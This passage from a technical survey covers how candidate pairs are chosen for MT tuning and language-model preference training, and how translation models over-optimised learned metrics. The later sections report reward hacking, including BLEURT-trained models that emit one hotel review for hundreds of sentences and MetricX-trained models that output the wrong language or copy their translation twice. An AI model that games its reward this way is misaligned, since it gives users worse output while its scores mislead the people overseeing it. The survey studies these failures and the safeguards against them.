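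Training on a candidate set means choosing the hope and fear candidates from a list. Chiang searched a compact graph of possible translations instead, because a list of 100 left out much worse fear candidates. Cherry and Foster, in *Batch Tuning Strategies for Statistical Machine Translation* (2012), found that lists were good enough. They trained the weights on fixed lists of 100 candidates, then added new candidates and repeated this for 15 rounds. Averaged over nine combinations of language pair and feature set, this scored 37.41 BLEU, against 37.40 for their version of Chiang's online method.

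Their comparison also included a loss that raises the highest-BLEU candidate and lowers a fear candidate. This loss averaged 37.29 and did worse than hope–fear selection in six of the nine settings. Minimum risk training, which needs no pair, averaged 37.37. These differences are small, and the methods approximated BLEU for single sentences in different ways, so the choice of target may not explain them.

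### Ramp losses

Gimpel and Smith (2012), in *Structured Ramp Loss Minimization for Machine Translation*, showed that many tuning methods amount to a choice of one output to raise and one to lower. They compared three ramp losses, which for a single sentence are

ramp 1 = max [s(Y) + cost(Y)] − max s(Y)

ramp 2 = max s(Y) − max [s(Y) − cost(Y)]

ramp 3 = max [s(Y) + cost(Y)] − max [s(Y) − cost(Y)]

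Each maximum is over all candidates, and the cost is higher for worse translations. If we set the cost to 0.65 − R(Y) in the example, so that D has zero cost, the losses are 0.48, 0.05 and 0.53. The Ramp 3 loss is always the sum of the other two.

| Loss | Raises | Lowers | Update in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp 1 | Model's top candidate | Fear | A up, B down |
| Ramp 2 | Hope | Model's top candidate | None, since both are A |
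| Ramp 3 | Hope | Fear | A up, B down |

In preliminary experiments, only ramp 3 worked well. Ramp 1 led to single-digit BLEU scores, probably because it raises the candidate the model already prefers. If B ranked first, ramp 1 would both raise and lower B, and nothing would change. Ramp 2 scored well on the tuning data but generalised poorly. It is the closest of the three to the max-margin loss, and both lower the model's top candidate, so this result is another reason to avoid lowering that candidate.

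To minimise ramp 3, Gimpel and Smith generate a list of 500 candidates for each sentence and pick one as the hope candidate. They keep the hopes fixed for five passes over the data, but choose a new fear candidate before every update. They then pick new hopes, and after ten such rounds they generate new lists. Fewer rounds on the same lists gave better results, and they suspect this is because it prevents overfitting to those candidates.

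With standard features, their method averaged 36.8 BLEU over seven test sets, against 36.6 for MERT. It was also less sensitive to the starting weights. With thousands of extra features, it had a clearer advantage over a method that selects pairs by their difference in reward.

### Pairs with the largest difference

Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, introduced this method, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO). The system keeps every candidate from every iteration in a growing pool. For each sentence, PRO then takes these steps:

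- draw 5,000 random pairs from the pool;
- discard pairs whose BLEU scores differ by less than 5 points;
- keep the 50 pairs with the largest difference;
- train a classifier to recognise the better translation in each pair, and use its weights as the system's new weights.

Hopkins and May favoured large differences because they cared more about ranking good translations above bad ones than about small distinctions. PRO performed about as well as existing methods. On one Urdu–English system, for example, PRO scored 18.2 BLEU and MERT scored 17.7.

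But a few very bad candidates can dominate the selection. In the example, the three largest differences are between D and E (0.85), A and E (0.80), and C and E (0.60). If PRO kept three pairs, it would lower E in all of them and leave out B, the bad translation that the model is most likely to produce.

In *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013) report an extreme case of this from tuning an Arabic–English system on the longer half of their tuning sentences. The table shows averages over the selected pairs.

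| Iteration | Words in better translation | Words in worse translation | BLEU of better | BLEU of worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 52.5 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 46.4 | 70.5 | 52.8 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 261.0 | 52.4 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 47.9 | 229.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |

In the first iteration, the better translations were slightly longer, so PRO learned to favour length and overshot. The system then produced very long, nearly meaningless outputs, which Nakov and colleagues call monsters. These had the lowest BLEU scores in the pool, so they appeared in the pairs with the largest differences. They also stayed in the pool, because it keeps old candidates. The classifier could easily tell a monster from a translation, but learning to do so helped it little in separating good translations from mediocre ones.

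The system tuned with PRO scored 44.57 BLEU, against 47.53 with MERT and 47.80 with MIRA, a margin-based method that Chiang also used. To test whether the BLEU approximation caused PRO's low score, Nakov and colleagues swapped PRO's and MIRA's approximations. MIRA still scored 47.59, while PRO fell to 21.35, so the problem was in PRO itself. They then tried several changes to how PRO selects pairs, with three runs for each.

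| Change to PRO | BLEU, tuned on longer half | Standard deviation | BLEU, tuned on all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.70 | 0.27 | 47.80 |
| Lengths differ by at most 5 words | 48.09 | 0.02 | 47.73 |
| BLEU differs by at most 10 points | 47.94 | 0.17 | 47.77 |
| Exclude BLEU scores over 2 standard deviations from the mean | 48.05 | 0.12 | 47.47 |
| Exclude BLEU scores over 3 standard deviations from the mean | 47.12 | 1.35 | 47.53 |
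| Accept pairs at random | 47.87 | 0.15 | 47.59 |

Even random pairs, chosen without the 5-point minimum, beat the pairs with the largest differences by more than 3 points. The looser outlier filter was unreliable, and such a filter stops working once monsters are so common that they count as normal. When the researchers tuned on all sentences, monsters did not dominate and none of the changes in the table improved the result. Nakov and colleagues recommend the length cap as a precaution because it does little harm when there is no problem.

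PRO can also overfit without monsters. With the extra features, it reached 29.4 BLEU on Gimpel and Smith's Urdu–English tuning data, compared with 27.8 for ramp 3, but it scored lower on both test sets (22.3 and 23.0, compared with 24.2 and 24.6). Cherry and Foster could not find settings for the 50-pair selection that worked for all their language pairs. They also note that PRO gives equal credit for every correctly ordered pair of candidates, although some pairs affect the final BLEU score much more than others.

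The contrastive-margin loss is an extreme form of PRO's selection, since it keeps only the pair with the largest difference. Shu and colleagues probably avoided monsters because they used ten beam candidates, which tend to resemble each other, and generated new ones for every update. The hinge also helps, because a monster that already trails the better candidate by the full margin has no effect. Monsters are a greater risk with sampled candidates, large sets or stored pools. A learned metric adds another risk because it may score degenerate text wrongly, as COMET-22 does with empty translations.

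Relative-margin training, which Neubig and Watanabe describe in a survey of tuning methods, adds a penalty for a large spread between the best and worst candidates, whereas the contrastive-margin loss widens that spread. The penalty reduces variation among the other candidates, so an unseen one is less likely to cross the margin.

### Pairs for language models

Preference training of language models raises the same problem. When a reward model has scored many answers to a prompt, developers commonly pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. For instance, *BEACON* (2025), which is mainly about when to stop sampling, uses the highest and lowest scorers of 16 samples as its baseline.

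Training on best-against-worst pairs can give worse results when the pairs are chosen from more samples. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on such pairs. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 45.2 per cent with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. They then kept the best of 400 samples as the chosen answer and varied the rejected one. In the table, μ is the mean reward of the samples for a prompt and σ is their standard deviation.

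| Rejected answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Worst | 42.01 |
| Nearest to μ − 2σ | 49.09 |
| Nearest to μ − σ | 48.27 |
| Nearest to μ | 48.21 |
| Nearest to μ + σ | 42.32 |
| Nearest to μ + 2σ | 28.42 |

If the rewards follow a normal distribution, only about nine of 400 samples score below μ − 2σ, so the answer at that point is roughly the tenth worst. Rejecting it instead of the worst answer raised the win rate by 7 points. Rejecting an average answer worked almost as well. Rejecting an answer close in quality to the chosen one did badly, with a win rate not far above the untrained model's 23.75 per cent.

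The best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. As with degenerate candidates, the task becomes easy without teaching the model much. However, Xiao and colleagues don't show that the worst answers were degenerate.

Their practical recipe is to use the best of all n samples as the chosen response and the worst of 5 random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although for a normal distribution it lies only about 1.2σ below the mean on average. The difference hardly matters, since anything from μ to μ − 2σ worked well. With this recipe, the win rate generally rose as n grew from 5 to 200, though it dropped slightly after 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

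The choice of the better answer matters too. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves, in an idealised setting, that a DPO step does not raise the probability of a high-reward answer that is missing from the training pairs. A large n is therefore useful mainly for finding a good answer to raise, though it also brings in more answers that the reward model overrates.

Training the reward model involves a related trade-off. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) compares pairing the best of N answers with the worst against pairing it with a random one. Larger N makes each comparison clearer but concentrates the data on fewer pairs. Suppose the model produced A to E with equal probability. With N = 2, each of the ten pairs would make up a tenth of the data. With N = 10, the pair D and E would make up about 79 per cent, and with N = 20 about 98 per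 cent. Such data would contain almost no direct comparisons among A, B and C.

Pukdee and colleagues found that, on real prompts, 2,048 pairs each chosen from N = 16 generated answers gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, although the smaller dataset required generating twice as many answers. Best-against-worst pairs beat best-against-random pairs when data was scarce, and the two performed similarly when it was plentiful. They therefore recommend a large N when labels are hard to obtain and a small N when they are easy to obtain, as with an automatic metric. They leave open how this choice affects a generator trained with the reward model.

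### Near-ties and degenerate answers

Pairs with almost equal rewards cause a different problem, because the weighting in a logistic loss such as DPO's ignores the size of the reward difference. Suppose A, D and E have ten tokens each, and we apply a logistic loss to their log probabilities with no reference model and β = 1. D's reward is only 0.05 higher than A's, but the model favours A over D by 4.2, so this pair gets a weight of 0.99. The model already favours D over E by 1, so that pair gets a weight of 0.27. The near-tie between D and A therefore has almost four times the influence of the pair D and E.

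*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) addresses this by weighting each comparison by a function of the reward difference. If the weight is just the difference, the example's weights are 0.05 and 0.23, so the clear-cut pair counts more. *MINT* (2026) still pairs the best and worst answers, judged by the lower of two quality scores, but discards pairs that are nearly tied.

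Requiring a minimum difference between the chosen and rejected answers doesn't exclude degenerate answers. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) also requires the chosen answer to be correct enough and free of repetition loops and mixed languages, and the rejected answer to have definite flaws. From the pairs that meet these requirements, the method keeps the four with the largest differences for each prompt. These rules screen the chosen answer for degeneracy, but they still allow a degenerate answer as the rejected one.

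*DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small models to read text from images, deliberately keeps degenerate outputs as rejected examples so that the model learns to avoid them. This makes sense if the model produces such outputs. In the terms of the example, a degenerate output that the model often produces is a fear candidate, while one that appears once in 400 samples is more like E.

*DCRM* (2025) considers both how far apart two answers are and how much their rewards differ. It selects the pair with the best combined value from all available answers, instead of automatically taking the extremes. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the selection during training. It first compares the best problem-solving strategy with every alternative, which gives clear differences, and then uses pairs within one strategy that differ by less than 0.15. Small differences may be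 more useful at that stage because the model has already learned the large ones.

Another rule selects answers by the model's own probabilities. As *RIMS* (2026) describes it, RoseRAG raises the least likely good answer and lowers the most likely bad one. The answer it lowers is close to a fear candidate, but the answer it raises is the opposite of a hope candidate. If A, C and D count as good, it first raises D and lowers B. After three steps of 0.1, D has overtaken C, so the fourth step raises C. If training continues, C ranks first after six steps, D after seven and A after eight. The rule keeps B and E low but does not determine which good candidate ranks first. *RIMS* criticises RoseRAG for discarding all the other pairs.

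### What speaks for each choice

Best-against-worst selection needs only the rewards, and within a fixed set it cannot make the top output worse by the metric. However, it can leave a bad translation ranked first. Suppose B started at −0.40 and therefore ranked first. The contrastive-margin loss would again reach zero after four steps, with D at −0.50 and B still first. Hope–fear selection would put A first in one step by raising A to −0.38 and lowering B to −0.50. Max-margin would also put A first in one step, since it would lower B to −0.50, below A at −0.48.

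Hope–fear selection is therefore better at correcting likely mistakes. It needs the model scores of all candidates, but beam search has already computed them, and the gradient still involves only two candidates. Model score and reward use different scales, so they must be weighted sensibly. Hope–fear selection also relies more on the model's scores, and would pass over D even if D really were the best translation. Shu and colleagues found model score almost unrelated to BLEURT, so a slightly higher model score is weak evidence of quality. The case for hope candidates rests more on keeping the change to the model small, and on results from linear systems trained for BLEU, than on model score as a measure of quality.

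Training can also use the order of the whole candidate list instead of a chosen pair. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Top-Rank Enhanced Listwise Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, trained a Chinese–English system this way on lists of 20 candidates. Their loss treats the correct order as a series of choices: the best candidate from the full list, then the best of the rest, and so on. With equal weight on every position, it averaged 38.88 BLEU on three test sets, against 38.70 for PRO and 38.52 for hope–fear selection from lists. Counting only the first five positions raised the average to 39.55, and steadily decreasing the weights, so that the first position counted 20 times as much as the last, raised it to 39.77. Errors near the top matter most because the user sees only the first candidate, and best-against-worst pairs give little information about these errors. Like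 other losses that use the whole set, this one needs more memory.

For a neural translation model with a memory limit and about ten fresh beam candidates, raising the best candidate and lowering the worst is a reasonable default, as long as someone checks whether the best-response reward rises. With dozens or hundreds of samples, the results of Nakov and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues both support rejecting a candidate that is clearly worse than the chosen one but not the worst available. If the metric is likely to overrate unusual outputs, a hope candidate is a safer target than the candidate with the highest reward.

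## What happened to translations when BLEURT was optimised

Two teams trained translation models directly on BLEURT, with very different results. In 2021, Shu and colleagues obtained English translations that people judged to be about as good as those from before this training, and perhaps a little more complete. In 2023, the model trained in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues, turned hundreds of unrelated English sentences into the same German hotel review. Few people would now train models this small or use BLEURT to train them, but newer systems trained on newer metrics have had both outcomes.

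### Four language pairs into English

Shu and colleagues trained Transformer translation models in the ordinary way for 100,000 iterations, then fine-tuned two versions of each with the contrastive-margin loss. One version used BLEURT as the reward, and the other used smoothed BLEU, which adjusts BLEU for single sentences. The data for the ordinary training ranged from 608,000 sentence pairs for Romanian to 4.5 million for German.

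| Into English from | BLEU: original | BLEU: trained on BLEU | BLEU: trained on BLEURT | BLEURT: original | BLEURT: trained on BLEU | BLEURT: trained on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

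Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores in all four cases and lowered BLEU scores in three. The BLEURT gains were small, between 0.02 and 0.14 times the standard deviation of 0.48 that Shu and colleagues measured for single translations. They report the gains as percentages, up to 80 per cent for Russian, but percentages mean little on a scale without a fixed zero.

Japanese stands out because BLEU fell by 8 points. For Japanese, the BLEURT-trained model's translations differed from the original model's by 12.3 tokens on average, in sentences of about 26 words, compared with under 5 tokens for German and Russian. Some of the Japanese BLEURT gain was available without so much rewording. Training on BLEU raised BLEURT by 0.020, about 40 per cent of the gain from BLEURT training, and also raised BLEU slightly.

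### What the human judges found

To check whether the translations had really improved, Shu and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers compared translations from German, Russian and Japanese, but not Romanian. For each language and each pair of models, three workers judged each of 50 sentences without knowing which model had produced which translation. They chose the better one, or neither, on three criteria:

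- adequacy, meaning that the content is relevant to the original and adds nothing to it;
- coverage, meaning how much of the original's information the translation keeps;
- fluency, meaning how natural and grammatical it is, whatever it means.

The researchers took the majority verdict of the three workers and discarded cases where all three disagreed. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first model named, combined across the three languages.

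| Comparison | Adequacy | Coverage | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained against original | 24 / 54 / 22 | 23 / 60 / 17 | 21 / 58 / 21 |
| BLEU-trained against original | 26 / 57 / 16 | 22 / 63 / 16 | 21 / 62 / 17 |
| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 27 / 49 / 23 | 25 / 53 / 22 | 23 / 55 / 23 |

This is not as clear a sign that BLEURT training improves coverage as Shu and colleagues take it to be. Three sets of 50 make at most 150 sentences, so 23 and 17 per cent correspond to about 35 wins and 25 losses. Sixty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. The BLEURT-trained model is ahead by about three sentences on adequacy and is not ahead on fluency. If the true rates were 23 and 17 per cent, an evaluation would need roughly 870 sentences to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

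The results for single languages are even weaker evidence. Typically, only 22 of 50 verdicts were decisive, so one model would have to win 17 to 5 to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. The BLEURT-trained model's best result against the original, on German coverage, was about 12 to 6.

The largest gap in the combined results is on adequacy, where the BLEU-trained model beat the original by about 39 sentences to 24. Chance alone would produce such a split about 8 per cent of the time. But the BLEU-trained model lost to the BLEURT-trained model on adequacy when workers compared the two directly. This inconsistency is unsurprising if most of the gaps are noise.

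The sample is large enough to rule out a collapse, though. If the model had begun to produce unrelated text, it would have lost nearly every comparison. Even on Japanese, where the fall in BLEU might suggest serious damage, the BLEURT-trained model won 26 per cent of the adequacy comparisons and lost 29 per cent. Its Japanese translations therefore differed from the original model's but were not obviously worse.

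The workers and BLEURT both compared translations only with the reference, so they were likely to miss errors where the reference was wrong or ambiguous. The instructions told the workers to treat the reference as a perfect translation, so they didn't need to know the source language.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations themselves, choosing from cases where BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 while smoothed BLEU had fallen by at least 3 per cent. They found 25 better than the original model's translation, 10 about equal and 5 worse. Most of the improvements were in meaning. In one, where the reference had "recent scientific achievements", the model changed "modern" breakthroughs to "the latest" breakthroughs. This suggests that when the two metrics strongly disagree, BLEURT is usually right. The sample can't show how often training helped overall, because it contains only translations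 that BLEURT scored much higher than before.

### Rare names and tied scores

While reading translations, Shu and colleagues also found some of almost the same quality with very different BLEURT scores. They constructed an example with the reference "Billy Donovan will be sixth coach of Zach LaVine." and two translations that differ only in the player's surname. The one with "Curry" scores 0.164 and the other scores significantly differently, though they consider the two about equally good. They suspect that rare words make BLEURT unreliable.

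Occasional odd scores matter more in training than when BLEURT grades finished systems, where such errors tend to average out over thousands of sentences. The training loss uses the highest and lowest scores in each candidate set. If BLEURT gives one candidate the highest score because of an unusual surname, the update makes that candidate more likely, just as it would for D in the five-candidate example.

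Smoothed BLEU has the opposite problem, because near-identical beam candidates often get exactly the same score. On Japanese, the score of the model's top candidate peaked after about 2,000 iterations, and training was less stable than with BLEURT. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the ties, which leave far fewer useful sentences than the batch size. If three quarters of the sentences in a batch had fully tied candidates, for instance, the update would average over only the remaining quarter, and its random error would double. Partial ties add more noise, because when two candidates share first place, the choice of which one to raise is arbitrary.

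This is a plausible explanation, but they don't report how many candidates were tied. BLEURT's continuous scores avoid the problem, but they rank candidates even when the difference between them is meaningless.

### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

Yan and colleagues tested metrics by fine-tuning a translation model on one metric and checking whether the others rose or fell. They paired English with German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They used BLEURT-20 and computed the risk loss on candidates from a beam search with a beam size of 12.

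In English-to-German translation, BLEURT rose by 15 per cent, BLEU fell to zero and COMET became negative. Yan and colleagues found that the most frequent output appeared 689 times among the translations of the 3,003 test sentences. The second most frequent appeared 386 times and differed from it by one capital letter. Together they made up 36 per cent of the translations.

The text is two clumsy German sentences that praise a hotel's location and staff twice. It includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". BLEURT gave it 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores highly against any reference.

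The collapse went beyond these two versions. The human references for the test set had an entropy of 11.55 bits, which is the value when every translation is different. The BLEURT-trained model's output had an entropy of 6.58 bits, so it was about as varied as a random choice from 96 sentences.

The original model is very unlikely to have proposed a hotel review for every sentence, so training probably reached that output in stages. Suppose a few candidate sets contain a phrase from such a review and BLEURT scores it too highly. The update makes the phrase more likely, later beam searches find longer versions of it, and these score higher still. New candidates help a model find better translations when the metric is right, but they also lead it to outputs that the metric overrates.

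### Two suspected causes

Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel review to biased training data. The English–German corpus contains many similar reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable." A model trained on it can easily produce such text whatever the source sentence, and BLEURT rewards it. They suggest that BLEURT's own training data has a related bias, which its synthetic examples may have amplified.

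They confirmed the first part by searching the corpus, but their explanation of why BLEURT scores the review so highly is a conjecture. Their other results show that hotel reviews in the corpus are not enough to cause a collapse, since the German–English model was trained on the same corpus and BLEURT training did it little harm. The English–Chinese model, trained on a different corpus, collapsed: its BLEURT score rose 29 per cent and its BLEU score fell 97 per cent.

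The other suspected cause is how BARTScore works. This metric scores a translation using the probability that BART, a text-generating network, assigns to the translation given the reference or the source, or to the reference given the translation. Yan and colleagues argue that such a metric gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate, and repetition is very easy to generate. After training on BARTScore, the German–English model's most frequent output was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over, which it produced 141 times. A variant of BARTScore that measures only the probability of the reference given the translation had universal suffixes, which are endings that can be added to a correct translation without lowering its score.

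Training on BARTScore cut BLEU by at least 98 per cent in five of the six directions. The exception was Finnish to English, where BARTScore rose by only 1.2 per cent.

### The metrics that did not collapse

No other metric led to a collapse. The table shows percentage changes for English to German at the point where the training metric was highest. UniTE is a learned metric that, like COMET, starts from the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa. Yan and colleagues tested it with and without access to the source sentence.

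| Trained on | Change in that metric | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| COMET | +13.4 | −14.8 | +1.7 | +13.4 |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1 | −31.7 | −0.4 | +2.7 |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7 | −39.1 | −2.4 | −4.3 |
| BLEURT | +15.0 | −100 | +15.0 | below zero |
| BARTScore | +92.2 | −100 | −79.8 | below zero |

COMET looks best among the learned metrics here. Training on it also raised BLEURT and UniTE in all six translation directions. Yan and colleagues say COMET and UniTE may be more robust, and they attribute the fall in BLEU to translations that keep the reference's meaning but change its wording.

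This may be too favourable to UniTE. In the version with access to the source, the UniTE score rose by 22 per cent, but scores fell on every metric outside UniTE, including BLEURT and COMET. Agreement between COMET and UniTE is also weak evidence, because Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same language model tend to move together. They acknowledge that their method can't detect a defect that all the metrics share. They did not ask people to rate the translations, so the experiment is much better evidence of a collapse than of an improvement.

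### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in several ways, and nobody has repeated either one with only a single change. The best-supported explanation is the direction of translation, because Yan and colleagues varied it themselves. Shu and colleagues translated only into English. The table shows the percentage changes in all six directions with BLEURT-20 as the reward, measured where BLEURT peaked.

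| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Updates before the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | +0.4 | −1.3 | +2.6 | 100 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3 | −3.7 | +1.0 | 250 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7 | −7.1 | +12.0 | 550 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2 | −51.2 | −8.0 | 1,400 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0 | −96.8 | below zero | 3,500 |
| English to German | +15.0 | −100 | below zero | 5,750 |

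For translation into English, the results resemble those of Shu and colleagues, in that BLEURT rose, BLEU fell and the translations did not collapse. The match is closest for German to English, where both teams used WMT14 training data. BLEU fell by 1.3 points in Shu and colleagues' experiment and by about 0.4 in the later one.

However, the table also shows that the more updates a model had before BLEURT peaked, the more BLEU it lost. The German–English model had hardly changed after 100 updates, especially as the learning rate rises gradually over the first 4,000. If that warm-up restarted for this stage, the learning rates of the 5,750 English–German updates add up to almost 3,000 times the total for the 100 German–English updates.

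Short training may have protected the models that translate into English, or BLEURT may have peaked early because no universal translation in English was easy to reach. The second explanation fits better with Yan and colleagues' report that the other metrics changed steadily when they trained models to translate into English. Translation direction therefore probably matters, but the table makes it look better tested than it was. The reason it would matter is unknown. BLEURT-20 may, for example, have learned from fewer or less varied ratings of German, Chinese and Finnish than of English.

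Shu and colleagues also used a different version of BLEURT, BLEURT-Base, which is smaller and older than BLEURT-20. Neither team trained the same model against both versions, so nobody knows whether BLEURT-Base would have been safer. The version can't be the whole explanation, because BLEURT-20 led to a collapse in some translation directions and not in others.

The contrastive-margin loss might also limit how far the model drifts, because it stops changing the model once the candidates are separated by the margin, whereas the risk loss continues. But new candidates can restart the changes, and a universal translation would be the best candidate in any set that contained it. Yan and colleagues avoided the collapse by mixing in ordinary token-level training, which is some evidence that the objective matters, but they didn't try a margin loss.

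The learning rates are hard to compare because the teams used different update rules. Shu and colleagues used plain gradient descent with a rate of 0.0001, so small gradients produce small changes. Yan and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each parameter's update so that even small gradients can produce large changes. Their standard schedule peaks at about 0.0007 for a model of this size. Yan and colleagues' models could easily have moved much further per update, but neither team reported a KL divergence or another measure of distance that would show whether they did.

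Both teams kept the checkpoint that scored highest on the metric they were optimising, so checkpoint selection does not explain the difference. It did make the collapse look worse. Early in the English–German run, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE all rose while BLEU and BERTScore fell, much as in the table for translation into English. A selection rule that also used COMET would have stopped there, but selecting by BLEURT meant continuing until the model was producing the hotel review.

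Both teams' models may have been changing in the same way, with Shu and colleagues stopping earlier. The early part of the English–German run fits this explanation, but it is a conjecture, and Shu and colleagues' short runs showed no sign of a later collapse.

### Newer systems and their reward hacking

Translation systems are now usually language models with billions of parameters, and developers train them on newer metrics, often several at once, but the problem persists. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used GRPO to train LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, on MetricX-24. They used the metric without reference translations because they had only untranslated text. After training, 92 per cent of the model's translations were in the wrong language.

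They found that MetricX, which scores translations from −25 to 0 (best), barely penalises output in the wrong language. For one English sentence that the model should have translated into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. A second learned metric, xCOMET, scored the Korean text 97.9 out of 100, so adding it to the reward would not have helped in this case.

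A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, wrote out every translation twice. MetricX receives the source, the translation and any reference as a single piece of text, so the second copy can pass for a reference that matches the translation perfectly. Liu and colleagues did not see this in the larger models, which instead switched languages, left things out or added material.

They repaired the reward by adding two checks. One program identifies the translation's language, and a translation in the wrong language gets the minimum score of −25. Another program matches words in the translation to words in the source, and the reward falls if either side has many unmatched words. The table shows the effect on translation out of the test languages. Both quality scores use reference translations, and xCOMET gives its minimum score to text in the wrong language.

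| Reward | Wrong language (%) | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.7 | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0 | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4 | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The human references average 62 tokens. With only the language check, xCOMET was highest, but spBLEU, a multilingual version of BLEU, was below the untrained model's score. Liu and colleagues attribute this to translations that add too much. A team that relied on xCOMET would have settled on this reward.

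People preferred the final model's translations to the original model's. The final model won 42 per cent of comparisons and lost 24 per cent when translating Azerbaijani to Portuguese, and won 51 per cent and lost 10 per cent when translating English to Kannada. These gains are much larger than Shu and colleagues', though the original model was weak in many of the languages, so it had more room to improve. The reward also had two safeguards that BLEURT training lacked, and the human evaluation can't separate their effect from MetricX's.

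Several other systems put safeguards into the reward. *PEGRL* (2026), which trains a model to translate and then edit its own translation, penalises excessively long outputs and gives no reward for leaving a translation unchanged if its estimated quality is below a threshold. *RIVAL* (2025) describes MT-R1-Zero as combining a learned metric with fixed rules. The reward model in *GRRM* (2026) ranks all the candidates for a sentence together, because judges that score them one at a time often miss small differences. But ranking them together can give a high relative score to the best candidate in a uniformly bad set.

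### Gains that people could confirm

Reward hacking can be harder to spot than output in the wrong language. In *Google Translate's Research Submission to WMT2025*, Finkelstein, Kovacs and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 on translations, then applied reinforcement learning with three rewards: MetricX-24 without references, a model that marks individual errors, and a general-purpose reward model. MetricX error scores, which in this version run from 0 (best) to 25, improved from 2.86 to 2.40. But COMET-22 fell from 84.4 to 83.7, and chrF, the character-matching score, fell from 44.2 to 37.4.

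Finkelstein and colleagues suspected that the system had overfitted to MetricX and compared it with a second one, which they had trained on MetricX with references. The language model Gemini favoured the first system when asked to choose between their translations, but the second did better when Gemini marked errors, with fewer accuracy errors but slightly more fluency errors. When the researchers read the translations themselves, they found that the first system's were more natural and often added helpful explanations, such as the full names of universities given only as initials, though the additions were sometimes wrong or invented.

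They chose the first system and noted that they could not rule out overfitting. Human judges later placed it in the top three groups of systems for 8 of 14 language pairs, and in the first group for English to Italian. That is a good result for a model of its size, but the judges did not compare it with the same model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their rankings whether optimising MetricX helped.

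The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), from the Google Translate Research Team, comes closer to answering this. The team used a similar procedure and added two rewards, chrF and a judge of how natural the text sounds. Professional translators marked errors in the output of the new 27-billion-parameter model and of Gemma 3, the model it started from. The new model was better for seven of ten language pairs, by 0.7 to 1.7 points on a scale where lower is better. It was about the same as Gemma 3 for the two pairs translated into German, and worse from Japanese to English, where it scored 13.4 and Gemma 3 scored 11.6.

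Improvement appeared more uniform in a separate automatic test, where MetricX scores improved for all 55 language pairs. For English to German, the MetricX error score fell by 27 per cent, but the translators found no improvement (2.3 against 2.2). The two tests used different texts, but MetricX was also one of the rewards, which makes its scores less trustworthy as evidence of better translation.

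The decline in Japanese-to-English translation came from mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became rarer. BLEURT scores rare names erratically, and Yan and colleagues cite a study that found COMET insensitive to names and numbers. A weakness of this kind in the rewards could explain the decline. The fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could also have caused it, since the translators judged only the combined effect of both stages.

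The widest reported gap between automatic and human rankings involves Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from the same contest. It came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. In the human evaluation, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), it did considerably worse than the best systems, though it was still the strongest entry among open models of up to 20 billion parameters. The organisers had already warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that automatic scores may favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own translations.

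Its developers had used preference optimisation. If the preferences came from metrics like those in the automatic ranking, which included MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi, over-optimisation would be an obvious explanation. This is only an inference, because the reward is not known. For the following year's contest, WMT26, the organisers planned to stop using automatic scores to drop weaker systems before human evaluation, and to have people evaluate every system except obviously bad outliers.

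## How far a reward model can be optimised before true quality falls

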